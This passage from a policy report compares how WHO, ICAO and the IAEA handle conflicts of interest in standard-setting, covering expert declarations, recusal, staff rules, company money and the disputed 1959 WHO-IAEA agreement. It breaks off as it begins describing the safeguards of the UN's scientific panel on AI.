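Advisers exaggerated more when the estimators knew about the advisers' incentive. Estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they did worse with disclosure than without it. The researchers suggest that advisers inflated their figures because they expected estimators to discount their advice, and may also have felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned.

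Unlike the participants in the coin experiment, members of a WHO committee are specialists who can challenge each other's evidence and who have reputations to lose. The experiment is better evidence about a lone adviser and an inexperienced reader. A health official who reads a guideline without access to the committee's discussion is in roughly the same position as that reader.

Later experiments suggest that how a conflict is disclosed matters. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people can feel pressure to follow advice they trust less, because rejecting it would imply that the adviser was dishonest. The pressure was weaker when someone else disclosed the conflict, or when people could choose in private. WHO already asks the chair to read out a summary of members' interests, which is probably better than having each expert announce their own.

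Disclosure requirements can also prevent conflicts of interest before anyone gives advice. Sah and Loewenstein reported in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict were more likely to avoid it if they would have to disclose it. A scientist who hopes to join a WHO committee may turn down a speaking fee for the same reason. The cases above would not show this effect because declaration forms do not list refused fees.

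*Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations* (Nejstgaard et al., 2020) combined existing studies of clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces and narrative reviews. Documents by authors with financial conflicts were about 26 percent more likely to favour the product they discussed. The estimate for clinical guidelines alone was the same, but too uncertain to rule out no effect. Companies may also prefer to hire experts who already like their products, in which case the payment would not have caused the opinion. The evidence justifies caution, but it isn't enough to determine how far to discount a particular guideline.

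### Declarations by staff

Staff draft the documents, choose the experts and assess the experts' declarations of interest. WHO requires annual declarations from staff at senior professional grades and above, heads of its country offices, people who buy goods and services, everyone in the ethics office, and staff who sit on its guidelines review committee. They must disclose any relationship they or their relatives have with the tobacco or pharmaceutical industry. The ethics office reviews the declarations, and the Director-General decides whether an interest is acceptable. Failure to file can count as misconduct. All staff need permission for outside work, even if unpaid.

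Under these categories, a mid-level officer who organizes a guideline may not have to file an annual declaration, even though that officer may be the first person to assess the experts' declarations. The officer must still report a relative's interest in a company that has dealings with WHO.

The UN Joint Inspection Unit sent questionnaires about conflicts of interest to 28 organizations for its 2017 review. It found that personal conflicts were "well covered in theory", while organizational conflicts remained "an unexplored territory" that it could not examine properly because the organizations had supplied too little information. Completion of ethics training was uneven, and organizations did not ask staff to reconfirm the code of conduct after joining.

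The Unit reports that the ethics officers who ran financial disclosure programmes were unconvinced of the programmes' purpose or "return on investment". Their criticism is significant because they have more reason than most to defend the system. An official who takes a secret payment is unlikely to declare it. The Unit still supports disclosure, partly because it makes dishonest staff easier to hold to account. For example, an organization may find it easier to prove that an official signed a false statement than that a payment changed a decision.

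The Unit also noted that the 2002 version of the shared standards of conduct for UN staff covered situations in which officials might "appear" to benefit improperly, but the definition in the version in force in 2017 no longer included appearances. WHO's public page *Declaration of interests* is stricter, telling staff that they must both act well and be seen to do so.

Rules on later employment are weaker. The Unit found that contracts did not address conflicts of interest after a person leaves. The UN Secretariat has had a cooling-off rule since 2006, but only for staff involved in procurement. For one year after leaving, they may not work for a supplier they dealt with, and for two years they may not approach former colleagues about purchases they handled. The rule does not cover someone who drafted a technical standard and then joined a company that benefits from it, although the standard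 could be worth far more to the company than a supply contract.

The Unit recommended that by December 2019 organizations write post-employment restrictions into their contracts and map the most common organizational conflicts of interest. It also asked for a mandatory disclosure form for everyone who joins, including people on short contracts, and for a report to each governing body on how to make financial disclosure more effective.

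Progress at WHO looks mixed. WHO has a declaration form for its non-staff workforce, which is close to what the Unit wanted, though the Unit's review may not have prompted it. In 2023, more than three years after the Unit's deadline, Gopakumar was still complaining that WHO had no public policy on organizational conflicts.

### Disclosure without recusal

The main criticism of declarations is that they leave the conflict in place. WHO acknowledges in its guidelines that public disclosure does not eliminate a conflict but lets other people assess the expert's views more critically. Readers must then judge how much the conflict affected the advice. A health official in a small country may learn that one member of a committee had a "significant" consultancy, but cannot know whether the member changed the recommendation or by how much. If the official behaves like the estimators in the coin experiment,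 he or she will discount the advice too little. Recusal avoids this problem because the conflicted member takes no part in the recommendation.

The usual objection to strict recusal is that it could leave a committee without the expertise it needs. In a small field, companies may have funded almost everyone who has done the relevant research. The remaining experts may know less, and they may have other loyalties, such as to a government or a campaign group. For this reason, the IPCC allows an exception for authors who can make a unique contribution.

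The need for expertise is a stronger reason to include a conflicted expert in the discussion than in the decision. A committee can question the expert, ask for the underlying data and then decide in the expert's absence, losing very little knowledge. However, the remaining members must understand the evidence well enough to disagree with the expert, and in a very new field they may not. A body could then keep the expert in the decision, but it should have to justify doing so in public.

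## Experts in a personal capacity: ICAO practice

ICAO writes many of its technical standards with people whose employers will have to follow those standards. It manages this conflict of interest mainly by asking experts to act in a personal capacity, meaning they speak for themselves and not for the state, firm or association that nominated them. The rule costs almost nothing to run and lets ICAO keep drawing on people who know how aircraft behave in service. However, it does not address their employers' financial stake in the result.

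### From panel to Council

Panels that work for the Air Navigation Commission develop most of ICAO's technical standards. ICAO lists 19 of them, on subjects from airport design to dangerous goods. The Airworthiness Panel, for example, is responsible for the provisions on aircraft certification, which affect every manufacturer. Panel members come from states and international organizations, a term that at ICAO includes industry associations. ICAO's secretariat provides a secretary for each panel, and the members elect one of their own as chair.

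Some panels have to consider industry's needs. The Trust Framework Panel works on the secure exchange of data between states, airspace users and companies that provide services to them. Its objectives include making sure that the needs of all these groups, and of "new entrants", are "duly considered in all deliberations". A company employee who argues for the company's needs on this panel is partly serving the panel's objectives, so it is hard to separate the panel's primary interest from the employee's secondary interest.

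The Commission gives each panel's draft a preliminary review before ICAO sends it out for comment in a "state letter", and a final review afterwards, according to IFATCA's *ICAO Air Navigation Commission & Panels*. The Commission's report to the Council is usually the last step before the Council decides, as IFATCA's *ANC Liaison* explains. Industry can take part at most of these stages:

| Stage | Who decides | Industry's part |
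|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The panel | Associations may nominate full members, who can vote and can become chair |
| Preliminary review | The 19 commissioners | Industry observers attend |
| State letter | Nobody; ICAO collects comments | Associations comment directly, and a company can ask its government to raise a point |
| Final review | The 19 commissioners | Industry observers attend |
| Adoption | The Council's member states | No vote, so a company has to persuade governments |

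Eight industry organizations observe the Commission's meetings. They represent airlines (IATA), airports (ACI), aerospace manufacturers (ICCAIA), air traffic control providers (CANSO), business aviation (IBAC), private aircraft owners and pilots (IAOPA), airline pilots (IFALPA) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA). The pilots' and controllers' federations often have different priorities from the companies that employ their members. None of the eight represents passengers or people who live near airports, who have to rely on governments to speak for them.

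An observer seat lets an association check early for proposals that could harm its members. IFATCA's liaison officer, for example, reported that the Commission's 229th session had proposed no amendments of significant concern to controllers. Associations also recruit for the panels. CANSO (2020), in a brochure headed "Have your voice heard", invites its members to ask how to join an ICAO panel, working group or task force. CANSO also keeps a team in Montreal, where ICAO has its headquarters, a presence that a passengers' group would probably struggle to afford.

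The 19 commissioners are the main check on the panels. According to ICAO's list for 1 October 2026, individual states nominated 17 of them and groups of European states nominated the other two. The Council appoints commissioners for three years and chooses the Commission's president each year. Commissioners must act independently of their nominators, but several come from countries with large aircraft manufacturers, such as the United States, France and Brazil. A commissioner who expects to return to a job in the home government may be reluctant to oppose a company that is very important to that government, even if no one has told them to support it.

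### The panel directives

The Commission's panels follow Doc 7984, ICAO's *Directives for Panels of the Air Navigation Commission*. The Council approved the sixth edition (2024) in November 2023. The rules below come from the fifth edition (2014), and the sixth may differ on some of them.

Under the 2014 directives, a panel member gives a professional opinion, which need not match the nominator's policy. The nominator pays the member's expenses. An international organization may nominate a full member with a vote, whether the organization represents airlines, manufacturers or a profession. Nominators must tell ICAO the nominee's role and qualifications. Where practicable, the panel records its discussions without naming the speakers.

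The 2014 text does not require a declaration of interests and has no rule on recusal. A nominee's role would normally reveal their main employer, which is the most important fact about many members. It would not reveal shares, a patent, a consulting contract or a spouse's job. WHO's form for experts covers all of these.

ICAO deliberately kept the rules light. According to the foreword to the 2024 edition, experience has shown that panels work best "as informally as practicable", so the Council set only broad directives. ICAO (2021) gives the same reason in separate directives for the panels on air transport and aviation security. Informality probably helps engineers solve technical problems, but it is less helpful when a member has a private reason to prefer one solution, because the other members have no procedure for raising the conflict and would have to challenge a colleague in person.

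According to the foreword, the directives also help states and organizations in choosing panel members and "instructing them in their duties". A nominator can explain a member's duties without dictating the member's opinions, so this is consistent with the personal-capacity rule. But an association is unlikely to choose an engineer who disagrees with its policy, so it may have little need to give instructions.

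The rule on expenses also affects who takes part. According to the foreword, the directives help states and organizations judge whether they can nominate anyone. A large manufacturers' association can afford to send a specialist to meetings for years, while a poor state may not be able to send one. IFATCA has members on 12 of the Commission's panels but none on six others, including those on airworthiness and accident investigation. Perks reports in *IFATCA's contribution to ICAO* that a panel elected one of the federation's members as chair in 2021, which he calls rare for an industry representative.

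### An engineer on the Surveillance Panel

The Surveillance Panel writes standards for airborne collision-avoidance systems, which warn pilots when another aircraft comes too close. Suppose a manufacturers' association nominates an engineer whose employer makes such a system, and the panel has to decide how early the system must give its warning. The employer can already meet the strictest figure under discussion, but a rival would need two years to redesign its product.

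The personal-capacity rule gives the engineer some freedom. If the association wants the strict figure and she thinks it would cause too many false alarms, she can say so without breaking a duty to the association. She can also change her mind during a meeting when somebody produces better data. A delegate with instructions would have to call the office first, and might have to defend a figure that everyone in the room knew was wrong. Technical discussion would be much slower if every member worked that way.

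An expert who serves in a personal capacity may still draw her salary from a manufacturer. She may own its shares and hope for promotion, and after the meeting she will return to colleagues who have spent years on its product. These ties can influence her even if nobody instructs her. She may sincerely believe that a strict requirement is safer, partly because she has long worked with a system that meets it.

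In Rodwin's terms, the rule creates the engineer's conflict of interest, because it gives her a duty that a lobbyist for the association would not have. Under ICAO's 2014 directives, handling that conflict depends on her conscience and her colleagues' knowledge of where she works, whereas WHO relies on declarations and recusal.

Leaving names out of the record protects the engineer both when she argues against her employer and when she pushes for its figure all week. The employer cannot read her remarks in the minutes, and a government that reads the report later cannot tell who argued for the figure. Votes are easier to trace to a nominator, which makes members more accountable but also lets a nominator see when its own member has voted against its policy. The nominator pays the member's expenses, so a member who wants to stay on the panel has a reason not to vote against that policy too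 often.

### The case for ICAO's approach

The best argument for ICAO's approach is that aviation companies, unlike cigarette makers, gain from effective safety rules. Industry sometimes presses governments to do more. African Pilot's *High expectations for 42nd ICAO Assembly* reports that IATA, the airlines' association, asked states to complete their accident reports promptly. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created ICAO, requires a final report within a year, but only 57 percent of accidents between 2018 and 2023 had a public one.

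The shared interest is weaker when safety is expensive. In the same set of requests, IATA asked regulators to protect the radio frequencies that aircraft depend on and to agree "realistic timelines for any retrofits". This is reasonable, since airlines cannot refit thousands of aircraft quickly. But airlines pay for the work, and each year of delay saves them money while the risk remains. They may therefore prefer a later date than an independent engineer would. The shared-interest argument hardly applies to noise or emissions, because much of the harm falls on people who are not airline customers.

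Defenders can also point out that the industry is divided. A manufacturer gains if a standard requires new equipment, but airlines have to buy that equipment. Airports and air traffic control providers argue with airlines over who should pay for improvements. If a manufacturer's engineer exaggerates the benefits of a new system, an airline's engineer on the same panel has the knowledge and the motive to object. This check disappears when every company on the panel wants the same thing, such as fewer reporting duties, or when only one company understands the technology.

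Another advantage of ICAO's practice is that affiliations are open. Everyone on a panel knows when the manufacturers' association has nominated an engineer, and can discount her views. This openness helps less when states nominate company employees, and it does little for outsiders who never attend the meeting.

States make the final decision. A company would have to get a biased figure past the Commission, every member state that comments and the Council. These stages are a better safeguard than anything in the panel directives, but only if somebody notices the bias. A government with its own test pilots and engineers might see that a warning time suits one product. Many governments have no such staff and would probably accept a figure that a panel of specialists had agreed on.

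There is little evidence on how often industry changes a standard for its own benefit. Associations do claim successes in other ICAO work. AviationPros' *ACI achieves landmark success at ICAO Assembly* credits the airports' association with the "single biggest change" to the Assembly's resolution on climate change, a call for states to support projects such as renewable energy at airports. An association has reason to exaggerate its influence to its members. The resolution is also a policy statement, which governments negotiate in the open. A changed tolerance in a technical draft would attract much less attention, and the association might prefer not to advertise it.

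### Rules for ICAO's staff

ICAO's written rules are stricter for its own staff than for panel members. The Service Code, as the UN Joint Inspection Unit quoted it in 2017, requires staff to avoid any conflict of interest. They may not help to manage a profit-making business, or hold a financial interest in one, if they or the business could benefit from the connection. Read literally, this rule would stop an officer who works on navigation standards from owning shares in a company that makes navigation equipment. The code's current ninth edition (ICAO, 2011) includes amendments up to March 2024, so the wording may have changed since the Unit's review.

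Only some ICAO staff have to file declarations. At the time of the review, these were directors and more senior officials, officers who certify spending, and staff who handle purchasing, travel, assets or benefits. ICAO received 106 conflict-of-interest statements in 2015. Staff submitted a short declaration of possible conflicts and a longer financial disclosure, both on paper. The ethics officer kept the financial disclosure in a sealed envelope in a secure place. A sealed form might help an investigator prove later that someone lied, but it cannot prevent a conflict unless someone reads it beforehand. The IAEA collected its declarations online but did not use extensive financial statements.

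These categories mostly cover staff involved in ICAO's own spending. A technical officer serving as a panel's secretary might influence a standard worth far more than any purchase ICAO makes, but would not have to file unless the officer was senior or also handled money. WHO has a similar gap for the mid-level officers who organize its guidelines.

Under its Framework on Ethics, ICAO has an independent Ethics Advisor who reports directly to the Secretary General and the Council. Reporting to the Council matters because an advisor who answered only to the Secretary General would find it awkward to question the Secretary General's own interests. In its report on 2025, the Ethics Office lists advice to staff, training, protection against retaliation and the two disclosure programmes among its tasks. Panel members are not staff, so these programmes would not normally cover the engineer on the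 Surveillance Panel.

### Money from manufacturers

ICAO also accepts support from the companies it writes rules for. Asian Aviation's *ICAO Assembly news in brief* lists Airbus and Boeing among those that made commitments at ICAO's first High-Level Resource Mobilisation Event, held around the 2025 Assembly. Most of the others were governments. The Assembly also endorsed a Strategic Fund that will use voluntary contributions to cover gaps in the 2026–2028 budget. ICAO calls the fund a "transitional and exceptional measure" for priority activities in its business plan.

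A contribution from Boeing or Airbus would raise few concerns if it paid for training in countries with weak safety oversight. If it paid for work on certification standards, it would be a serious institutional conflict of interest, because ICAO would depend on a manufacturer's money while writing rules for its aircraft. WHO bans company contributions for normative work for this reason. We found no published ICAO rule of that kind and no public policy on screening corporate donors, although ICAO may have both. ICAO's *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly 2025* has sections on partnerships and on ethics, so ICAO at least reports to its member states on both subjects.

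As at WHO, a shortage of money makes such offers harder to refuse, so the budget gap makes a clear rule more urgent.

### Conflicts of interest in accident investigations

ICAO addressed conflicts of interest more directly when it recently amended Annex 13, its rules for accident investigations. The state where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the same state may own the airline or run the control tower. Even honest, well-qualified investigators would then have to decide whether their own government was at fault.

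A state in this position could ask someone else to investigate. ICAO's Accident Investigation Panel has been studying how regional investigation organizations could help states that lack the resources for a large investigation, and they might also help a state that cannot investigate independently. Such an organization would need its own funding and staff, because investigators on loan from the same government would have the same conflict of interest.

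The amendment covers aircraft accident investigators but not the panel members who may later write a new standard in response, even though a manufacturer can have as much at stake in the standard as in the accident report.

### ICAO's checks compared with WHO's

ICAO has some of WHO's checks, mainly for staff, and relies on review by states where WHO would examine an expert's interests:

| Check | WHO | ICAO |
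|---|---|---|
| Due diligence on outside parties | Required under FENSA, with a shorter procedure for low-risk cases | No equivalent found; nominators supply a panel member's role and qualifications |
| Declarations by experts | Required before an expert advises on a standard | Not in the 2014 panel directives |
| Recusal | WHO may limit an expert's role or exclude the expert | Not in the 2014 panel directives; the Commission and states review the draft instead |
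| Company employees | May supply information, but may not decide | May be full panel members with a vote |
| Company money for standards | Banned | No public rule found |
| Declarations by staff | Required for senior and certain other staff | Required for senior staff and those who handle money |

ICAO could add a declaration form and keep its informal panels, since nominators already submit some of the information. Recusal would be harder. If the engineer had to leave the vote on warning times, most others who build or buy collision-avoidance systems might have to leave too. ICAO would also have to decide whether the same rule applied to an official whose government owns an airline. WHO has the option of hearing experts without letting them decide, but this would work at ICAO only if enough panel members had no stake in the product.

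## Separating regulation from promotion: IAEA practice

A declaration of interests can reveal one person's conflict, but it helps little when the conflict comes from an organization's own responsibilities, as when a government owns an airline and also investigates its crashes. Under nuclear law, an organization that promotes the technology should not also regulate it. The IAEA recommends this separation to every state, and a treaty makes it binding for nuclear power plants. But the IAEA's own founding document tasks the agency with both spreading nuclear technology and writing safety standards for it.

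### Why promoters make poor regulators

Suppose an energy ministry has promised cheap electricity for the winter, and one of its inspectors finds a cracked pipe in a reactor. A two-month shutdown would raise prices, and the inspector's superiors would have to explain it to the minister who made the promise. The inspector may own no shares in the operator and may never have met its lobbyists, so a declaration form would not reveal the pressure, which comes from the ministry's other task of keeping electricity cheap.

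Inside one ministry, a superior could end a dispute with the inspector verbally and leave no record. Moving the inspector to a separate regulator does not make safety any cheaper, but it means the minister has to persuade or overrule another body, which is hard to do quietly.

Japan had a similar arrangement until the Fukushima accident in 2011, with its nuclear safety agency inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. After the accident, according to a UK government policy brief, Britain's Chief Nuclear Inspector advised ministers in October 2011 to consider creating a regulator that could "clearly demonstrate" its independence from bodies that promote or use nuclear energy. The government made the Office for Nuclear Regulation a statutory body with its own legal responsibilities.

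### What states have to do

The binding rule is Article 8 of the *Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which governments negotiated between 1992 and 1994, after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. In a booklet on the treaty, IAEA (2024) credits national regulators and the agency itself with much of the work. Article 8 requires each state to have a regulatory body with adequate authority, competence, money and staff (Centre for International Law, 1994). Each state must also take appropriate steps to ensure "an effective separation" between that body's functions and those of any organization concerned with "the promotion or utilization of nuclear energy". The word "utilization" extends the rule to companies that run reactors as well as ministries that promote nuclear energy.

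The article requires a separation of functions, so a state could argue that two offices under one minister comply if neither interferes with the other. It also covers only civil nuclear power plants on land and the storage and handling facilities on their sites, so it does not apply to radiation sources in hospitals. States report on their compliance before review meetings, held at least every three years, where other states can question them. The preamble calls the treaty an "incentive Convention", and the main incentive to comply is probably to avoid the embarrassment of a poor report.

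The IAEA's safety standards apply the principle to all facilities that create radiation risks, but states choose whether to follow them. The main text, GSR Part 1 (Rev. 1), sets requirements for a country's legal and regulatory framework. GSG-12, the IAEA safety guide on how to organize a regulator, quotes its requirement that the regulator be "free from any pressures associated with political circumstances or economic conditions". The regulator must also be free from pressure by government departments and licence holders. No public body could meet this standard literally, and GSG-12 acknowledges that a regulator works within the state's laws and budget and cannot be absolutely independent. It therefore calls for "effective independence" in decisions on safety.

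GSG-12 is most specific about funding. The regulator needs adequate and stable funding through a mechanism set out in law. The parts of government that develop, promote or operate nuclear technology should not decide or approve its budget. The regulator may charge fees but should not depend on fines, presumably because it would gain from finding violations. Fees also carry a risk, because a regulator that closes a reactor may lose that reactor's annual fee, so whoever approves its budget has to be willing to make up the difference.

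A regulator's independence also depends on its staff's expertise. A regulator that cannot check an operator's calculations has to trust them, even if the two organizations are separate. GSG-12 therefore recommends that regulators have enough in-house expertise to judge what operators and outside advisers submit. Advisers should be impartial and free from conflicts of interest, and the regulator remains responsible for the decision. Finding impartial experts is difficult in a country with one nuclear operator, where almost everyone with reactor experience may have worked for it.

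A regulator should deal with operators frankly but formally, and GSG-12 says that independence does not require hostility. The operator has the prime responsibility for safety, and the regulator should not take over the operator's tasks. An inspector who helped design a repair would later have to judge her own work.

The IAEA also sends peer-review teams to check how states apply these rules. Its report on the United Kingdom's review has a section on the regulator's establishment and independence (IAEA, 2024).

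### Two tasks in one Statute

Article II of the IAEA Statute directs the agency to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity". Article III authorizes it to encourage research and practical uses, including electric power, and to help states obtain materials and equipment. The same article also authorizes the agency to set standards that protect health and minimize danger to life and property.

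Critics call this an institutional conflict of interest, meaning a conflict that belongs to the organization itself. NIRS (2000), an American anti-nuclear group, objects to the agency's role in "both promotion and regulation" and argues that IAEA studies of the health effects of radiation would add another conflict. If such a study found serious harm, the agency would have to publish evidence against the technology it promotes.

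The IAEA cannot license or close a reactor, and a state can decline to apply its standards, so "regulation" is too strong a word for most of its safety work. Its safety and promotion work overlap most in the agency's own projects. When a state asks for help with a reactor, the agency may arrange the supply of fuel and equipment and help find financing, and its safety standards then apply to the work. Strict standards could delay a project that the agency has spent years supporting.

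The IAEA's arrangement looks weak by the agency's own tests for national regulators. One Director General is responsible for all the staff, and one Board of Governors recommends a single budget to the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all member states. The Statute reserves at least ten Board seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology, including the production of raw materials such as uranium. These states often have strong regulators, but also reactors to sell or uranium to export. They do not control the budget, since the General Conference elects another 22 members and the budget needs a two-thirds majority. But a national regulator whose budget passed through such a board would have trouble satisfying GSG-12.

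The rule that national regulators should be separate from bodies that promote nuclear power applies only partly to the IAEA. A national regulator makes binding decisions about particular companies, and a biased one can leave a dangerous reactor running. Any bias at the IAEA would appear more gradually, in a weaker requirement or a health question that nobody studies.

### The 1959 agreement with WHO

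The best-known accusation of this kind concerns radiation and health. The IAEA's Board approved a draft agreement with WHO in September 1958. According to the IAEA's *Relations with Specialized Agencies* (1958), the agreement would take effect once the General Conference and the World Health Assembly had approved it. The Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung, a German political foundation critical of nuclear power, dates its conclusion to 28 May 1959. Activists usually call it WHA 12-40, after the Assembly's resolution.

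Under the disputed clause, which Down To Earth's *At atom's mercy* quotes, either organization must consult the other when it plans a programme in which the other has a substantial interest. The aim is to settle the matter by mutual agreement.

Opponents read this as a veto. Truthout's *The World Health Organization in Thrall to the Nuclearists* claims that the IAEA has used the agreement to keep WHO from carrying out its health mandate, and describes a vigil by two activists outside WHO's headquarters in April 2014. Chris Busby, a radiation researcher quoted in an opinion piece in The Guardian, called the agreement "an unacceptable conflict of interest" and wanted the two organizations to dissolve it. The subject returned to the news after Fukushima. Global Issues' *HEALTH* (2011), a copy of a report by the news agency IPS, covers IndependentWHO, a coalition of NGOs that blames the agreement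 for what it sees as WHO's inactivity on radioactive contamination. Jean Ziegler, then vice-president of an advisory committee to the UN Human Rights Council, told IPS that WHO had given up responsibility for the victims of nuclear accidents.

The critics' evidence comes mainly from Chernobyl. Down To Earth reports their complaints that WHO waited five years before visiting the most contaminated areas and did not publish the proceedings of its 1995 and 2001 conferences on the disaster. They also object that WHO put the deaths at fewer than 50, while a work published by the New York Academy of Sciences in 2009 put them at nearly a million.

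The comparison of death tolls is misleading. WHO's figure counted only deaths that experts had already attributed directly to radiation by 2005. The same assessment, which WHO carried out with the IAEA and others, projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the most exposed people. That is still far below a million, but the gap comes from differences in scientific methods that outsiders can examine, and does not show that the IAEA suppressed anything. The delay and the missing proceedings are more relevant. They could reflect pressure from the IAEA, but also Soviet secrecy, a shortage of money or ordinary bureaucratic slowness.

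The critics overstate what the agreement's text says. *WHO-IAEA conspiracy*, an anonymous wiki article hostile to the anti-nuclear movement, replies that the agreement gives the IAEA no veto. The source is partisan, but the clause supports it on this point. Each organization must consult the other and seek agreement, but neither needs the other's permission. The IAEA's Statute also requires the agency to consult the relevant UN bodies when it sets safety standards, so WHO has a say in the IAEA's work too.

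An agency can also influence research without a veto. A WHO official who plans a study of cancer near nuclear plants has to raise it with an agency whose purpose is to expand nuclear energy, and so has a reason to avoid proposals that would cause months of argument. If the official drops the most awkward question in advance, the files will show no refusal, which makes the charge hard to prove or dismiss. The best evidence would be the two secretariats' correspondence on particular studies, which they could publish.

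In a recent resolution on radiation and health, member states affirmed WHO's "principal role in providing guidance on radiation and health", in collaboration with the IAEA and several other bodies (WHO, 2026). The resolution's title includes the words "Preparedness and Response", according to *WHO Resolution on Radiation Protection* (2026), a notice from ICNIRP, a scientific commission that works with WHO. This wording is hard to reconcile with Ziegler's claim that WHO leaves nuclear accidents to the IAEA, at least as a description of current policy, but it does not establish how freely WHO chose its research after Chernobyl.

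WHO and the IAEA could keep the useful part of the clause and remove most of the suspicion. WHO would tell the IAEA about planned health studies and ask for its data, but the agreement would state that WHO alone decides what to study and publish.

### Departments, states and trust

The IAEA's defenders point out that the agency has one department for nuclear energy and another for safety and security. This helps with daily work, since an engineer drafting a safety standard does not report to the people advising a government on its first reactor. But both department heads answer to the same Director General, who also has to present the agency's record to states that want help with nuclear power. The separation would be firmer if the head of safety could report directly to the Board and had a budget that the Director General could not cut alone.

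Another reply is that states, not the secretariat, approve the standards, so a promotional bias among the staff would have to survive review by many governments, including some that oppose nuclear power. This review is a real check on the text, but a weaker one on what the secretariat chooses to draft. Governments may also have a promotional bias of their own, since a state that is building reactors may want lenient standards as much as any company does.

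Defenders also argue that operators are more open with a body they trust. The IAEA generally cannot enter a power plant to review its safety unless the state invites it, so it depends on goodwill in a way that a national regulator does not. Its Statute forbids staff from revealing industrial secrets, which should make companies more willing to share them. But confidentiality and tact can earn this trust without a promotional role, as GSG-12 implies when it says an independent regulator need not be an adversary.

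A promoter also has reason to care about safety, because a serious accident in one country can turn voters against nuclear energy in others. This is probably why the IAEA, which promotes nuclear energy, has produced demanding standards for reactor design. The incentive is much weaker after an accident, when a high estimate of the number of victims would harm the industry and a low one would reassure the public. The case for keeping the IAEA out of health research is therefore stronger than the case for taking reactor standards away from it.

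Splitting the agency in two would fully separate regulation from promotion, but it would probably require amending the Statute, which needs a two-thirds majority in the General Conference. That majority could be hard to reach because many member states joined largely for the technical help.

### Who reviews the standards

The people who review a draft standard come from outside the secretariat. States nominate senior regulators to the five review committees, and senior government officials make up the Commission on Safety Standards.

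Choosing regulators to review drafts gives the IAEA some of the independence that its own structure lacks. If states follow Article 8, these reviewers come from bodies that have no duty to promote nuclear energy. But a nominee from a regulator that takes orders from its state's energy ministry will have a conflict of interest. The IAEA's peer reviews of national regulators therefore also help protect its own standards.

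Only states sit on the Board. Industry bodies such as the World Nuclear Association, which represents nuclear companies, can comment at committee meetings as observers but cannot take part in decisions. A company can also ask its government to submit a comment during the review by member states.

Committee members normally represent their countries, unlike ICAO's panel members, who serve in a personal capacity. A regulator from a country that exports reactors may therefore argue openly for a standard that suits those exports. Other members can give her argument less weight for that reason, but they cannot expect her to drop it.

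### Rules for staff and outside experts

The IAEA's rules for individuals are stricter in one respect than the common standards for UN staff, which no longer mention apparent conflicts. The agency's ethics guide, as quoted by the UN Joint Inspection Unit in 2017, covers private interests that "might interfere, or appear to interfere" with a person's duties. It also tells staff to avoid situations where they could seem to let someone else benefit from their decisions. An officer drafting a standard on reactor pumps would have at least an apparent conflict if her husband worked for a pump manufacturer. The Statute also bars staff from seeking or receiving instructions from anyone outside the agency.

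Senior staff declare every year that they comply with the staff rules and the ethics policy. So do staff whom the Director General designates in finance, purchasing, human resources, legal work and internal oversight. Such a declaration is less useful than a list of interests because it gives a reviewer little to check. Ethics advisers in the human resources division handle the forms, and they are less independent of management than an ethics office that reports to the governing body. The officer drafting the pump standard would not have to file unless she was senior or the Director General had designated her. WHO and ICAO have similar gaps.

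The IAEA applies a version of its standards of conduct to people who are not staff, such as consultants. This matters because the Statute requires the agency to keep its permanent staff to a minimum, which makes it more dependent on outside help. It is unclear whether the rules also cover members of the standards committees and peer-review teams, or whether they declare their interests in some other way. Reviewers may have significant interests to declare. For example, an expert from a country that hopes to sell a reactor to the state under review has a reason to avoid criticizing that state's regulator.

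The position on company money is also only partly clear. Under the Statute, the General Conference approves the rules for accepting voluntary contributions, so the secretariat cannot set those terms alone. It is an open question whether the rules bar a reactor manufacturer from paying for work on reactor standards, as WHO's framework would bar a drug company from paying for a guideline.

The agency still had no definition of an institutional conflict of interest at the time of the Unit's 2017 comparison. Without one, an ethics adviser would have no agreed term for the tension in the Statute, but could use existing rules to deal with the conflict involving the officer's husband.

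### The four bodies side by side

WHO has rules for every safeguard in the table below. The tobacco conference focuses on one industry, and ICAO and the IAEA rely more on review by states.

| Safeguard | WHO | Tobacco treaty conference (COP) | ICAO | IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Tobacco and arms industries | Tobacco industry; governments may meet it only when regulation strictly requires | None found; company employees may sit on panels | Nuclear industry not excluded; national regulators must be separate from it |
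| Screening | Due diligence and risk assessment, with a shorter procedure for low-risk cases | Checks on observers, journalists and the public; none on interests of state delegates | None found for panel members beyond their role and qualifications | States choose committee members; further checks unclear |
| Expert declarations | Required; WHO publishes a summary of relevant interests | Required of the Bureau; optional for individual delegates | Not in the 2014 panel directives | Unclear for committee members and peer reviewers |
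| Recusal | WHO may limit an expert's role or exclude the expert | Unclear for the Bureau; states are told not to send industry employees | Not in the 2014 panel directives | Unclear for committee members and peer reviewers |
| Private money | No company money for standards; limits on other gifts | Guidelines tell governments and officials to refuse tobacco money | Accepts company support; no public rule found on money for standards | General Conference approves rules on voluntary contributions; limits on company money unclear |
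| Observers | Business associations in official relations may attend and speak, without a vote | NGOs whose aims fit the treaty, without a vote | Eight industry and professional bodies observe the Air Navigation Commission | Industry associations may attend standards committees, without deciding |

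## The conflict-of-interest rules of today's international AI bodies

As of October 2026, no intergovernmental body sets binding worldwide safety rules for advanced AI, although some governments and scientists want one. In September, 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human control. UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted a call to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. In October, about 400 scientists proposed a body to set containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which is based on Reuters. A few days earlier, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had told Reuters that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with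 rogue AI.

The existing bodies have narrower tasks. A UN panel assesses research, and an EU panel helps enforce the AI Act, a regional law. Both need experts from a field that industry largely funds, but their rules on who may join differ greatly.

### What the UN resolution requires

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has 40 members. They summarize research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI in an annual report and shorter briefs on particular subjects. The panel will not "set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy", according to the UN's *FAQ*.

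The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), usually known as resolution 79/325, created the panel in August 2025. It contains four safeguards:

- Members serve in a personal capacity, for three years.
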